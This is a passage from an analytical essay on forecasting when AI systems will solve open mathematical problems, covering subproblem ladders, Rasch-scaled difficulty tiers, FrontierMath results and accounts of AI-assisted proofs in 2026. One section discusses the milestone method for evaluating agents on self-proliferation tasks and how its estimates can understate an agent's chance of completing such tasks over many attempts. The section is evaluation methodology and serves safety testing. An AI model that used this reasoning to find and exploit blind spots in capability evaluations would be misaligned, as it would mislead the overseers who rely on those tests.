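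A defender of partial credit can reply that graders should reward obstacles overcome, not pages written, as the definition of a breakthrough requires. This works well when somebody knows what the obstacle is. Each contributor to First Proof described the main idea of the solution in advance, so a referee could see that the rejected geometry submission had some of the contributor's ideas but lacked the most original one. For an open problem, graders have to guess which obstacle is central, and a solution may avoid it.

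The defender can also argue that a warning doesn't have to predict which problem will be solved. Final steps vary in difficulty, so a system that overcomes a growing number of central obstacles across a large set of problems should eventually complete some of the proofs. This is plausible unless the final steps all require an ability that the system lacks.

OpenProblemBench suggests that completing a proof is partly a separate ability from overcoming its central obstacle. Astra's submissions earned a breakthrough or a solve in 16% of reviews and Kimi K3's in 12%, a fairly small difference. But 87% of those reviews were solves for Astra, against 50% for Kimi K3. An evaluator who combined the two levels would miss most of the difference between the models. It would be better to report separately how often a system overcomes a central obstacle and how often it then completes the proof. If only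 the first figure rises, the system is getting closer to solutions without getting better at finishing them.

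## Chains of subproblems leading to an open problem

With a subproblem ladder, the evaluator fixes the stages beforehand and tests each one separately, whereas partial-credit grading judges how far a failed attempt got. The ladder replaces one rare success with several more frequent ones. If a system sometimes passes each stage, the evaluator can estimate its chance of passing all of them without having seen a full solution.

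### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a system has to pass four stages to solve a problem. Its chance of a solve is

P(solve) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where P(2 | 1) is the chance of passing stage two after passing stage one, and so on. This holds however the stages are related. The chain model *q*ᵏ is the special case in which all the factors are equal.

In this invented example, an evaluator measures the factors by starting the system 40 times at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already done. The evaluator tests one system in year one and its successor in year two.

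| Stage | Passes in 40 runs, year one | Passes in 40 runs, year two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| 2 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) |
| 3 | 4 (10%) | 6 (15%) |
| 4 | 10 (25%) | 14 (35%) |
| All four (product) | 0.15% | 0.63% |

The evaluator used 160 runs each year. If the estimates are right, 160 full attempts would have had a 79% chance of producing no solution in year one, and still a 36% chance in year two. On the ladder, the system passed every stage in both years, and its estimated solve rate rose fourfold.

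A rate *p* measured in *n* runs has a squared relative error of about (1 − *p*)/(*np*), and these squared errors add across stages. In year one they are 0.100, 0.058, 0.225 and 0.075 for the four stages, or 0.46 in total. Almost half of the total comes from stage three, where passes were rarest. The estimate of 0.15% therefore has a relative standard error of about √0.46, or 68%, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.57%. An evaluator would need about 1,450 full attempts to match this precision. Even so, the fourfold rise between the two years has a *p*-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant.

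Consistent errors are worse because more runs don't reduce them. If the prepared starting points make a pass 20% more likely at each stage than in a full attempt, the estimate will be 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1 times the true value with four stages and 6.2 times with ten.

The floor effect can also recur at a single stage. If the system had failed all 40 runs of stage three, the product of the stages' success rates would be zero, however well it did on the other stages. The evaluator could split stage three into smaller parts, but only if they knew roughly how to solve it.

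### The milestone method and its critics

Phuong and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to dangerous capabilities and called it the milestone method. They tested whether AI agents could carry out tasks relevant to self-proliferation, such as setting up their own infrastructure. They divided each task into ordered milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone.

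Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-examine one of the results in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. On a task with four milestones called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had assumed that the success rates at the four milestones were independent and that, before testing, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Given each model's forty failures, they were 97.5% sure that its success rate on the full task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures on the whole task would have put that limit at about 9%, so the lower limit comes almost entirely from multiplying the four milestone success rates together.

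That multiplication can give an inaccurate estimate. Højmark and colleagues (2024) analysed the bias and variance of the milestone method and reported that it can underestimate how often agents succeed in full runs.

One way this can happen is that the same hidden factor affects every milestone. In an extreme example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a condition holds in a fraction *r* of all campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone when it holds and none when it doesn't. Say *r* is 1% and there are two milestones. An evaluator who tests each milestone from a fresh start measures 1% twice and multiplies the results to get 0.01%. The true chance of completing the task is 1%, a hundred times higher. Multiplying is valid if the second number is the chance of passing the second milestone *after passing the first*, which is 100% here, but the prepared runs measured the overall chance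 of passing it, which is 1%.

The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out routes that skip a milestone. It may be too high because an evaluator's prepared state is likely to be tidy, while an agent that got to the same point alone may have left broken files behind or be relying on a wrong assumption. Evaluators can compare the estimate with full runs only on tasks that agents complete fairly often, but they need the method most for tasks that agents almost never complete.

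### What a failure erases

An agent in use may try thousands of times, so a developer rarely cares about a single run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a *clean sheet*, a test record with no successes, implies about a long campaign. In their model, the agent has a budget of *B* attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone rather than a run at the whole task. What a clean sheet implies depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

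Suppose each of *k* milestones has the same small success probability *p*. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all *k* milestones in a row. Such a streak could start at about *B* points in the campaign, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ, so the risk is about *Bp*ᵏ.

If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, a failure wastes only that attempt. The agent then needs *k* successes anywhere among its *B* attempts. There are about *B*ᵏ/*k*! ways to place these successes, so the risk is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!.

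With four milestones, a one in a thousand chance of success at each, and 100 attempts, the risk is one in 10 billion if a failure erases all progress and about one in 240,000 if it erases none. Doubling the budget *B* doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16.

The forty failures on "Implement paper" therefore support very different budgets, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the success rate at every milestone were 8.81%, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so the record can't exclude rates that high. If the agent starts over after each failure, a streak of four successes could begin at *B* − 3 places in a budget of *B* attempts. The risk is then at most (*B* − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.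 A computer-assisted proof that uses the exact risk instead of this upper bound extends the budget to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes complete the task, and the budget shrinks to 10.

The difference is much larger for larger budgets. To show with the same confidence that the risk over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, a developer would need about 1,200 failures in the first situation and about 16 million in the second. Agents that save their work only at certain checkpoints fall in between. With enough attempts, such an agent will almost certainly complete the short stretches between checkpoints, so the developer should focus its tests on the long ones.

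Mathematical research mostly preserves progress when an attempt fails. A lemma that Lean has accepted stays proved, so an agent can store it and move on to the next. Once somebody publishes the lemma, other developers' agents can use it too. An evaluator who measures a low success rate on each lemma and assumes that an agent must prove them all in a row without failing would badly underestimate the chance that a long effort succeeds.

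All of these budgets depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests can't check. Under this assumption, the agent's success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as its rate from any state it reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if its own preparation leaves it better placed than the evaluator's did. The model also excludes skipped milestones and alternative routes. Even the cautious budget of 10 could therefore be too large.

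### Ladders when nobody knows the route

Evaluators can write milestones for "Implement paper" because people know how to implement a paper. With an open problem, mathematicians can usually name easier questions near the target, but those questions are related to it in different ways:

- A special case makes the same claim about fewer objects, for example only about even numbers.
- A weaker bound makes a less precise claim about all the objects.
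- A necessary lemma is a statement that a particular proof can't do without.

A proof of the open problem also proves its special cases and weaker bounds. A system's chance of solving the problem is therefore no higher than its chance of proving any one of them, and a system that can't prove an easy special case is unlikely to solve the whole problem. Success on a special case is less informative than failure, because the method may rely on whatever makes that case special.

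If a set of lemmas together implies the target, the chance of proving them all is a lower bound on the chance of solving the target. But a different proof may need none of them, so failing to prove one doesn't show that a model can't solve the target.

The milestone method needs stages that every solution passes through and that together are enough for a solution. Nobody can confidently list such stages for an open problem. Two famous problems solved in 2026 had easier subproblems that were solved shortly before, so they show what an observer could have learned from an imperfect chain of subproblems.

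### From a zero-free strip to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Before 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the range.

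Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that by early September an unreleased version of Claude had already improved a bound related to the hypothesis, on which mathematicians had worked for decades. The work took a day and a half, about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), this means that the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). For primes below 10²⁴, the bound would fall from roughly 10²¹ to roughly 10¹².

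On 20 November, 45 days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted the proof.

Mathematicians had immediately recognized the importance of the zero-free strip. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already followed from it. But they were talking about its implications for number theory, not about how soon the hypothesis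 itself would be resolved.

At least one leading mathematician, Terence Tao, expected a long wait. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador places the podcast five weeks before the proof, which would be after OpenAI released the strip, although Tao may have recorded the podcast earlier.

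A remark by the mathematician Frank Calegari, which Leech and colleagues quote, helps explain why this warning was hard to interpret. Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the strip without also proving the full hypothesis. Suppose a mathematician had given the hypothesis a 1.0% chance of being proved in 2026 and the strip a 1.1% chance. Since the hypothesis implies the strip, on hearing only that AI had proved the strip, this mathematician should have raised the chance for the hypothesis to 1.0/1.1, or 91%. But nearly all of that 91% came from the possibility that a single proof would settle both. AI proved only the strip, an outcome the mathematician had given a chance of about 0.1% and had probably never thought through.

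The final proof doesn't seem to build on the strip. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes, which holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges of numbers. Analysis shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would break this limit. A symmetry then excludes zeros below 1/2. The argument reaches 1/2 directly, without starting at 7/8 and working down. Alpöge's code also doesn't import OpenAI's proof, since its only direct dependency is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. However, 17 million lines of code could easily contain some of the same reasoning.

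A weaker result in OpenAI's release turned out to matter more than the strip. Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. The strip excludes them, but the release also contained a separate argument that excluded only these zeros. Alpöge recognised it as the simplest form of a method that Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, and strengthening that method led to the full proof. Alpöge didn't say so publicly at the time. Other mathematicians were also studying arguments against Siegel zeros, and on 20 October *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed a public experiment to explore them. Someone who ranked the subproblems by logical strength would have watched the strip and overlooked the argument that led to the full proof.

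The real lemmas became known only after the proof was complete. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements in classical terms. A system's success rate on those thirteen might have been an excellent warning, but Rubinstein found them by taking apart the finished proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could have listed them in September. Zador automatically sorted the proof's steps into 35 fields of mathematics and found that they fell in 12, more fields than for any of the four other proofs compared.

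The number of steps was no easier to guess than their content. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems, again produced with Claude. It had about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

Any account of what the proof relies on is still provisional. In Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, experts said that Alpöge's own outline made no sense to them. The column notes that the result seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI, so the proof is evidence of what Claude and Alpöge can do together. Testing Claude alone on a chain of subproblems might have underestimated that joint ability.

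### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can *blow up*, meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The question is easier if a smooth outside force may push the fluid. A blowup without any force would settle this version too, because a force of zero is smooth.

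In this chain, an expert did warn in advance. On 3 September 2026, Tao (2026) wrote that it was increasingly realistic to expect a solution produced mainly by AI. Four days later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published blowup results, with a smooth force, for three simpler equations. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) judged that blowup for Navier–Stokes, with a force and even without one, now looked "very feasible" in the near future.

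Tao based his forecast on how the method worked. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had figured out how to build a blowup in layers. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction, which makes the flow more violent near the blowup time. The correction doesn't satisfy the equations exactly, so the outside force has to make up the difference. They then add a finer correction, and so on. If the corrections to the flow are fairly large while the corrections to the force are tiny, the flow blows up in the limit and the force stays smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy help from AI, found a variant that worked for two more of the simpler equations, and Tao thought it very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

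OpenAI announced its solution with a force on 8 September (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Tao's second post appeared only a day earlier, when OpenAI presumably had most or all of its proof. The post of 3 September came five days before the announcement. The lower rung could have provided more notice, because Alpöge and Buckmaster spent several weeks making their proofs readable before they published, but during those weeks only they and the people they told could have acted on it.

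The forecast of 7 September came 74 days before the proof of blowup without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster released on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI. With it they released a proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

The layered method couldn't simply carry over to the later proof, because without an outside force nothing can make up the difference that each layer leaves. As Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the later proof instead starts from a computed approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao forecast the right target, although the method that prompted his forecast was not the one that succeeded. Experts had expected the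 self-similar route, but not the route to the Riemann hypothesis.

Some of the most informative steps here weren't special cases, weaker bounds or lemmas. Blowup for the Euler equations, for example, counted as a warning for Navier–Stokes because similar methods seemed likely to work for both, even though neither blowup result implies the other. A product of conditional probabilities along a fixed chain would have left it out. Tao made the connection partly by listening to Buckmaster explain the main ideas in a half-hour phone call, and a benchmark can't record that kind of evidence.

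### How often the next rung follows

The strip result came 45 days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of blowup with a force came 73 days before the proof of blowup without one. Neither interval is a safe estimate of lead time, because these two chains attracted attention when AI solved the final problem. Chains in which AI proved a special case and then got stuck are much less well known.

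OpenAI's October release provides a fairer sample. According to Leech and colleagues, it covered 372 open problems, and OpenAI says that it solved special cases in 27% of them without solving the whole problem. This gives about 100 partly solved problems, all as of the same date and chosen without regard to what happened next. Anyone can record when each is fully solved. If five of the 100 are solved within 60 days, a special case implies about a 5% chance of a full solution in that time, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. If 50 are solved, every new special case is a serious warning that a full solution may soon follow.

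Even this rate would not measure the ability of a fixed system, because new models arrive during the 60 days. Publishing the solution to a lower rung can also help cause the later solution it is used to predict. For example, OpenAI published the argument about Siegel zeros, and a mathematician at a rival company used the argument's method.

Expert judgement is worth testing on the same 100 problems. For each special case, mathematicians could estimate the probability of a full solution within 60 days and say whether they expect the same method to extend. Tao's forecasts were good for Navier–Stokes and, if Zador's recollection is accurate, far off for the Riemann hypothesis. A hundred dated forecasts would show whether experts can tell which special cases will soon lead to a full solution, or whether forecasting with the average rate is just as accurate.

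## Problem sets sorted by difficulty

The easier questions around the Riemann hypothesis were hard to use as a warning because nobody knew which of them were steps toward a proof. A problem set sorted by difficulty avoids this because its easier problems don't have to be steps toward the harder ones.

### Estimating ability from four levels

Suppose the invented institute adds thirty easier problems to its ten famous ones, ten at each of three levels. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the system's ability minus the problem's difficulty. Say the four levels have difficulties of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and each year's best system attempts each of the 40 problems once.

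| Year | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 6 (famous) | Total solved | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 23 | 3.6 |

A calculator is enough to work out the last column, because in the Rasch model the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of solves equals the actual number. The year-two system solved 17 problems. An ability of 2 would give it chances of 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% at the four levels, or 15.2 expected solves, which is too few. An ability of 2.4 gives 92%, 60%, 17% and 3%, or 17.1 expected solves, which is close enough.

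Each estimate has a standard error of a little under 0.5, so the rise of 2.5 over two years is far too large to be chance. If ability keeps rising by 1.25 a year, the year-four system should solve 2.4 of the famous problems on average. The institute's actual result of four solves would then be unsurprising. The forecast is rough, with a 95% range of about one to six solves, but the institute could have made it a year before the first famous problem was solved.

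The most informative difficulty levels change over time. In year one, the two easiest levels provide 87% of the information about ability, and the famous problems provide less than 2%. By year three, the two middle levels provide most of the information, and the easiest level provides 5%.

The forecast depends on how much harder the famous problems are than the rest. If their difficulty were 9 instead of 6, three zeros would still be the likely result, so the zeros can't be used to tell which figure is right. But with a difficulty of 9, the same calculation would predict only 0.2 solves in year four.

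### Factoring records

For some problems, a single number largely determines the difficulty. RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product, and longer products are harder to factor. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such products, from 100 to 500 decimal digits, and challenged anyone to factor them. Each number is either factored or not, but the record lengths still form a trend over time.

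| Number | Decimal digits | Bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 100 | 330 | 1991 |
| RSA-120 | 120 | 397 | 1993 |
| RSA-155 | 155 | 512 | 1999 |
| RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 2020 |

The number field sieve, the method behind the later records, needs a time that grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of the number of digits. If computing power also grows exponentially, the cube root of the record length should rise in a nearly straight line. In 2000 the computer scientist Richard Brent fitted such a line to past records:

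year = 1928.6 + 13.24 × (number of digits)^(1/3)

The line predicts a date of 2010 for factoring RSA-768, which has 232 digits, and a team led by Thorsten Kleinjung factored it in December 2009. Later progress was slower than the line predicts. The line puts a 250-digit record in 2012, eight years too early, and a 1024-bit record in 2018.

These records informed the choice of key lengths. RSA-155 was as long as the 512-bit keys that many online shops still used in 1999, so the warning came too late for those shops. After RSA-768, Kleinjung's team estimated that a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor, and advised phasing out 1024-bit keys within three to four years. The US standards agency NIST disallowed 1024-bit keys for new digital signatures after 2013. In early 2020 the record was still 829 bits, so anyone who followed the advice had years to spare.

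Ranking problems by difficulty doesn't show when each will be solved. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored a 129-digit number in 1994, using a better algorithm and far more computing power. A problem can also stay unsolved after people become able to solve it. Nobody factored the 180-digit RSA-180 until 2010, five years after the longer RSA-200 was factored, because few people had tried.

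### FrontierMath's four tiers

Most mathematical problems have no built-in measure of difficulty like a digit count, so somebody has to judge how hard they are. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems with known answers that a program can check. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) describes the four tiers. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early doctorate. For Tier 4, professors and postdocs condensed research projects of several weeks into single questions. The benchmark currently has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

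The top scores on Tier 4 rose from near the minimum to near the maximum in 14 months. The table also gives the logarithm of the odds of success, which increases linearly with ability in the Rasch model if the problems are equally hard.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | −2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
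| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3.7 |

The June score comes from Epoch AI, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The September score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Scores on the difficulty tiers rose before results on open problems did. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by March 2026 AI systems had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems on the separate test of open problems. Someone who followed only the open problems would have missed eight months of rapid improvement.

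Part of the jump between March and June may come from a change in the test. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. In the scores, a faulty problem looks the same as an extremely hard one, because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

This casts doubt on the estimate in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025. In one experiment it describes, GPT-5 made a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and still solved none. Some of those problems may have gone unsolved because they contained errors, not because they were far too hard for GPT-5. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3.

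That 87% is also slightly lower than its 88% on Tier 4. The difference is well within chance, but Tier 4 is supposed to be harder, and for this model it clearly no longer was by much. A tier describes how hard a problem is for people who solve it the way its author intended, and AI systems often use a different method. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that earlier systems had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Another contributor noted in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the problems vary greatly in how easily a model can guess the answer.

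### The gap above Tier 4

Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the 68 Erdős conjectures. These scores allow a rough form of *test linking*, putting different tests on one scale by giving them to the same system. If the problems within each set are equally hard, Astra's log-odds are 3.7 on Tier 4 and −3.5 on the Erdős conjectures, so the conjectures are about 7.2 units harder.

Linking two tests requires a score on each that is neither 0% nor 100%. Without Astra's two solves, an evaluator would have known only that Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of Tier 4 and none of the conjectures. Since zero out of 68 is compatible with a solve rate of up to 4.3%, the gap in difficulty between the two sets could have been anything above 5.1 units. Astra's Tier 4 score would have predicted anywhere from no solves to about 14. The evaluator could have seen from Tier 4 that ability was rising quickly, but not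 how much further it had to rise before a model could solve any of the conjectures.

The 41 private Tier 4 problems and the 68 conjectures are both nearly useless for measuring Astra's ability, which falls almost exactly halfway between their difficulty levels. Together they give about as much information as 12 problems that Astra had an even chance of solving.

Some existing problems fall inside the gap. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra solved seven of the ten problems in its October round, all of which had solutions of at most 12 pages. AI judges accepted an average of 14% of Astra's submissions on the 82 problems of OpenProblemBench. The budgets and checks differed, so these scores only roughly rank the two sets by difficulty. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate, since seven solves are compatible with a true solve rate from 35% to 93%.

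To fill the gap properly, an evaluator could collect several dozen unpublished theorems with longer proofs and sort them by how many weeks each took to prove. Theorems published after a model's training data ends would also work, if the model has no internet access. A third source is Epoch AI's warm-up problems, which have known solutions and are variants of its open problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that models could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open problems, and sometimes gave up when they recognised a problem as open. Harder variants could fill the space between the two. Forty problems that a model had an even chance of solving would measure its ability to within about 0.3 units.

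Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* links many benchmarks in this way. Its leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. The uncertainty range around each recent score is about six points wide, so the index shows the trend over a year much better than the difference between successive models.

A single scale can also hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Forecasts of mathematical solves should therefore use mathematical problems where possible.

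### Open problems graded by notability

FrontierMath: Open Problems has levels too, but they describe how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI defines four:

- *Moderately Interesting*: mathematicians posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- *Solid Result*: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved problems like this one.
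- *Major Advance*: the typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- *Breakthrough*: the typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and the solution might be among the year's best results in mathematics.

The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, and Epoch AI runs each model four times on each. It estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the checking program could accept. At low solve rates, these problems have little effect, lowering the log-odds by about half a unit at most. But a perfect system would score only somewhere between 60% and 90%, and nobody could be sure that it had solved everything solvable. Daniel Litt, a member of the editorial board, accepts that Epoch AI will never know when the benchmark is saturated.

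Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark because it retires solved problems. Percentages would also be misleading, because the easiest problems tend to be solved first. The remaining problems are then harder, so a new model could score lower than its predecessor without being any worse. Recording the date of each solve and counting the solves at each level makes more sense.

Even that count depends on which problems Epoch AI keeps. In July, it removed two problems because their checkers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One of them, which the January announcement had given as its example of a Breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. In the same update, Epoch AI dropped a hypergraph problem as not notable enough, although *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had reported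 that the solution to this problem matched the rating its contributor gave in advance. By mid-September, Epoch AI had also removed a problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

The way Epoch AI credits solves has also changed. In August, mathematicians working with AI found the polynomial with the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23, January's example of a Major Advance. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because one of the mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a different problem, which three people and Claude had solved together. In September, it introduced a third label, "human + AI", relabelled several problems, and suggested counting "human + AI" solves as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes or no.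 Relabelling can therefore raise the number of AI solves at a level from zero without any new solves.

### Judging the difficulty of an unsolved problem

Dan Romik, another member of the editorial board, calls a problem's open status a strong and honest signal of its difficulty. Thomas Bloom, the third member, is more cautious because mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty. Open status is stronger evidence of difficulty when people have tried harder to solve the problem.

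If every success rate was equally likely beforehand and *n* independent attempts have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Contributors to the January version estimated that only two to four mathematicians had tried and failed to solve some problems, while 50 to 100 had failed to solve others. The chance of success is one in four after two failures and one in 102 after a hundred, a difference of about 3.5 units on the Rasch scale. Mathematicians share methods, so their attempts aren't independent, and they rarely publish their failures. Still, the number of serious attempts seems a better guide to a problem's difficulty than its age.

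A problem's age can be a misleading measure of its difficulty because an old problem may have been neglected. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on had been forgotten until Bloom's website popularised them. Age can mislead even for a celebrated problem. Astra solved Problem 1, which was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open, but failed on most of the others.

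Prize money is also an ambiguous measure of difficulty. In the RSA challenge, prizes rose with the length of the number to be factored, from $10,000 for 576 bits to $200,000 for 2048 bits, so they tracked difficulty. Erdős's prizes reflected his view of a problem's importance, its difficulty or both. Bloom left some open problems with large prizes off the list of 68.

Experts have mostly underestimated how soon AI would solve problems at a given level. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, Terence Tao thought AI might need several years to solve its hardest problems, then Tier 3. Epoch AI once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but it solved the last one 14 months after launch. In mid-2026 Romik expected any AI breakthrough in at least the next year to have a fairly short proof and probably to be a counterexample or a rare object. The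 first proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a few months later and had 17 million lines.

A rating can be wrong about when problems will be solved and still put them in the right order, which is what the Rasch model needs. Bloom's list would allow a test of this. Pairing each of the 17 conjectures that Epoch AI listed as solved by 29 October with each of the 51 others gives 867 pairs. If larger prizes mark harder problems, the unsolved conjecture in a pair should usually have the larger prize. If it did in only about half of the pairs, leaving out ties, prizes would not track difficulty for AI. Prizes and ages suit this test because nobody can adjust them in hindsight, unlike an expert's rating made after the solutions appeared.

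### Importance is not difficulty

OpenAI's October release suggests that important open problems may not be harder than average for AI, though they ought to be, since important problems attract more attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published full or partial results on 372, including 90 of the 500 that an AI ranking rates as the most important in mathematics. If all 500 were among the problems attempted, the model got results on 18% of them and 8% of the rest.

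OpenAI may have spent more effort on the important problems, and an AI ranking may favour problems that suit AI. But important problems also have decades of partial results and related theory, which gives a system more to work with. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the Riemann hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November, three weeks after Epoch AI counted 51 of Bloom's much less famous conjectures as still unsolved.

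An evaluator therefore needs two labels for each problem, one for how much a solution would matter and one for how hard the problem seems. In January, Epoch AI suggested summing up its benchmark with statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major advances". Such a summary is a sensible record of what AI has contributed to mathematics, but it could fail badly as a warning system. If a problem's importance doesn't track its difficulty for AI, the first Major Advance could come before most of the Moderately Interesting problems are solved.

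## Solve rates across large pools of conjectures

If a pool of several hundred or several thousand conjectures varies widely in difficulty, an AI system can probably solve some of them, and the share it solves can rise long before it solves a famous one. Researchers don't have to rank the problems first. They do need to know how many problems the system attempted as well as how many it solved, and AI developers have often announced only the number solved.

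### Successes without attempts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of Astra had obtained on ten problems. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many problems the company had spent money on without solving them. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a rumour on a social network for mathematicians that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%. The published results would look the same if the team had tried only those ten, for a success rate of 100%.

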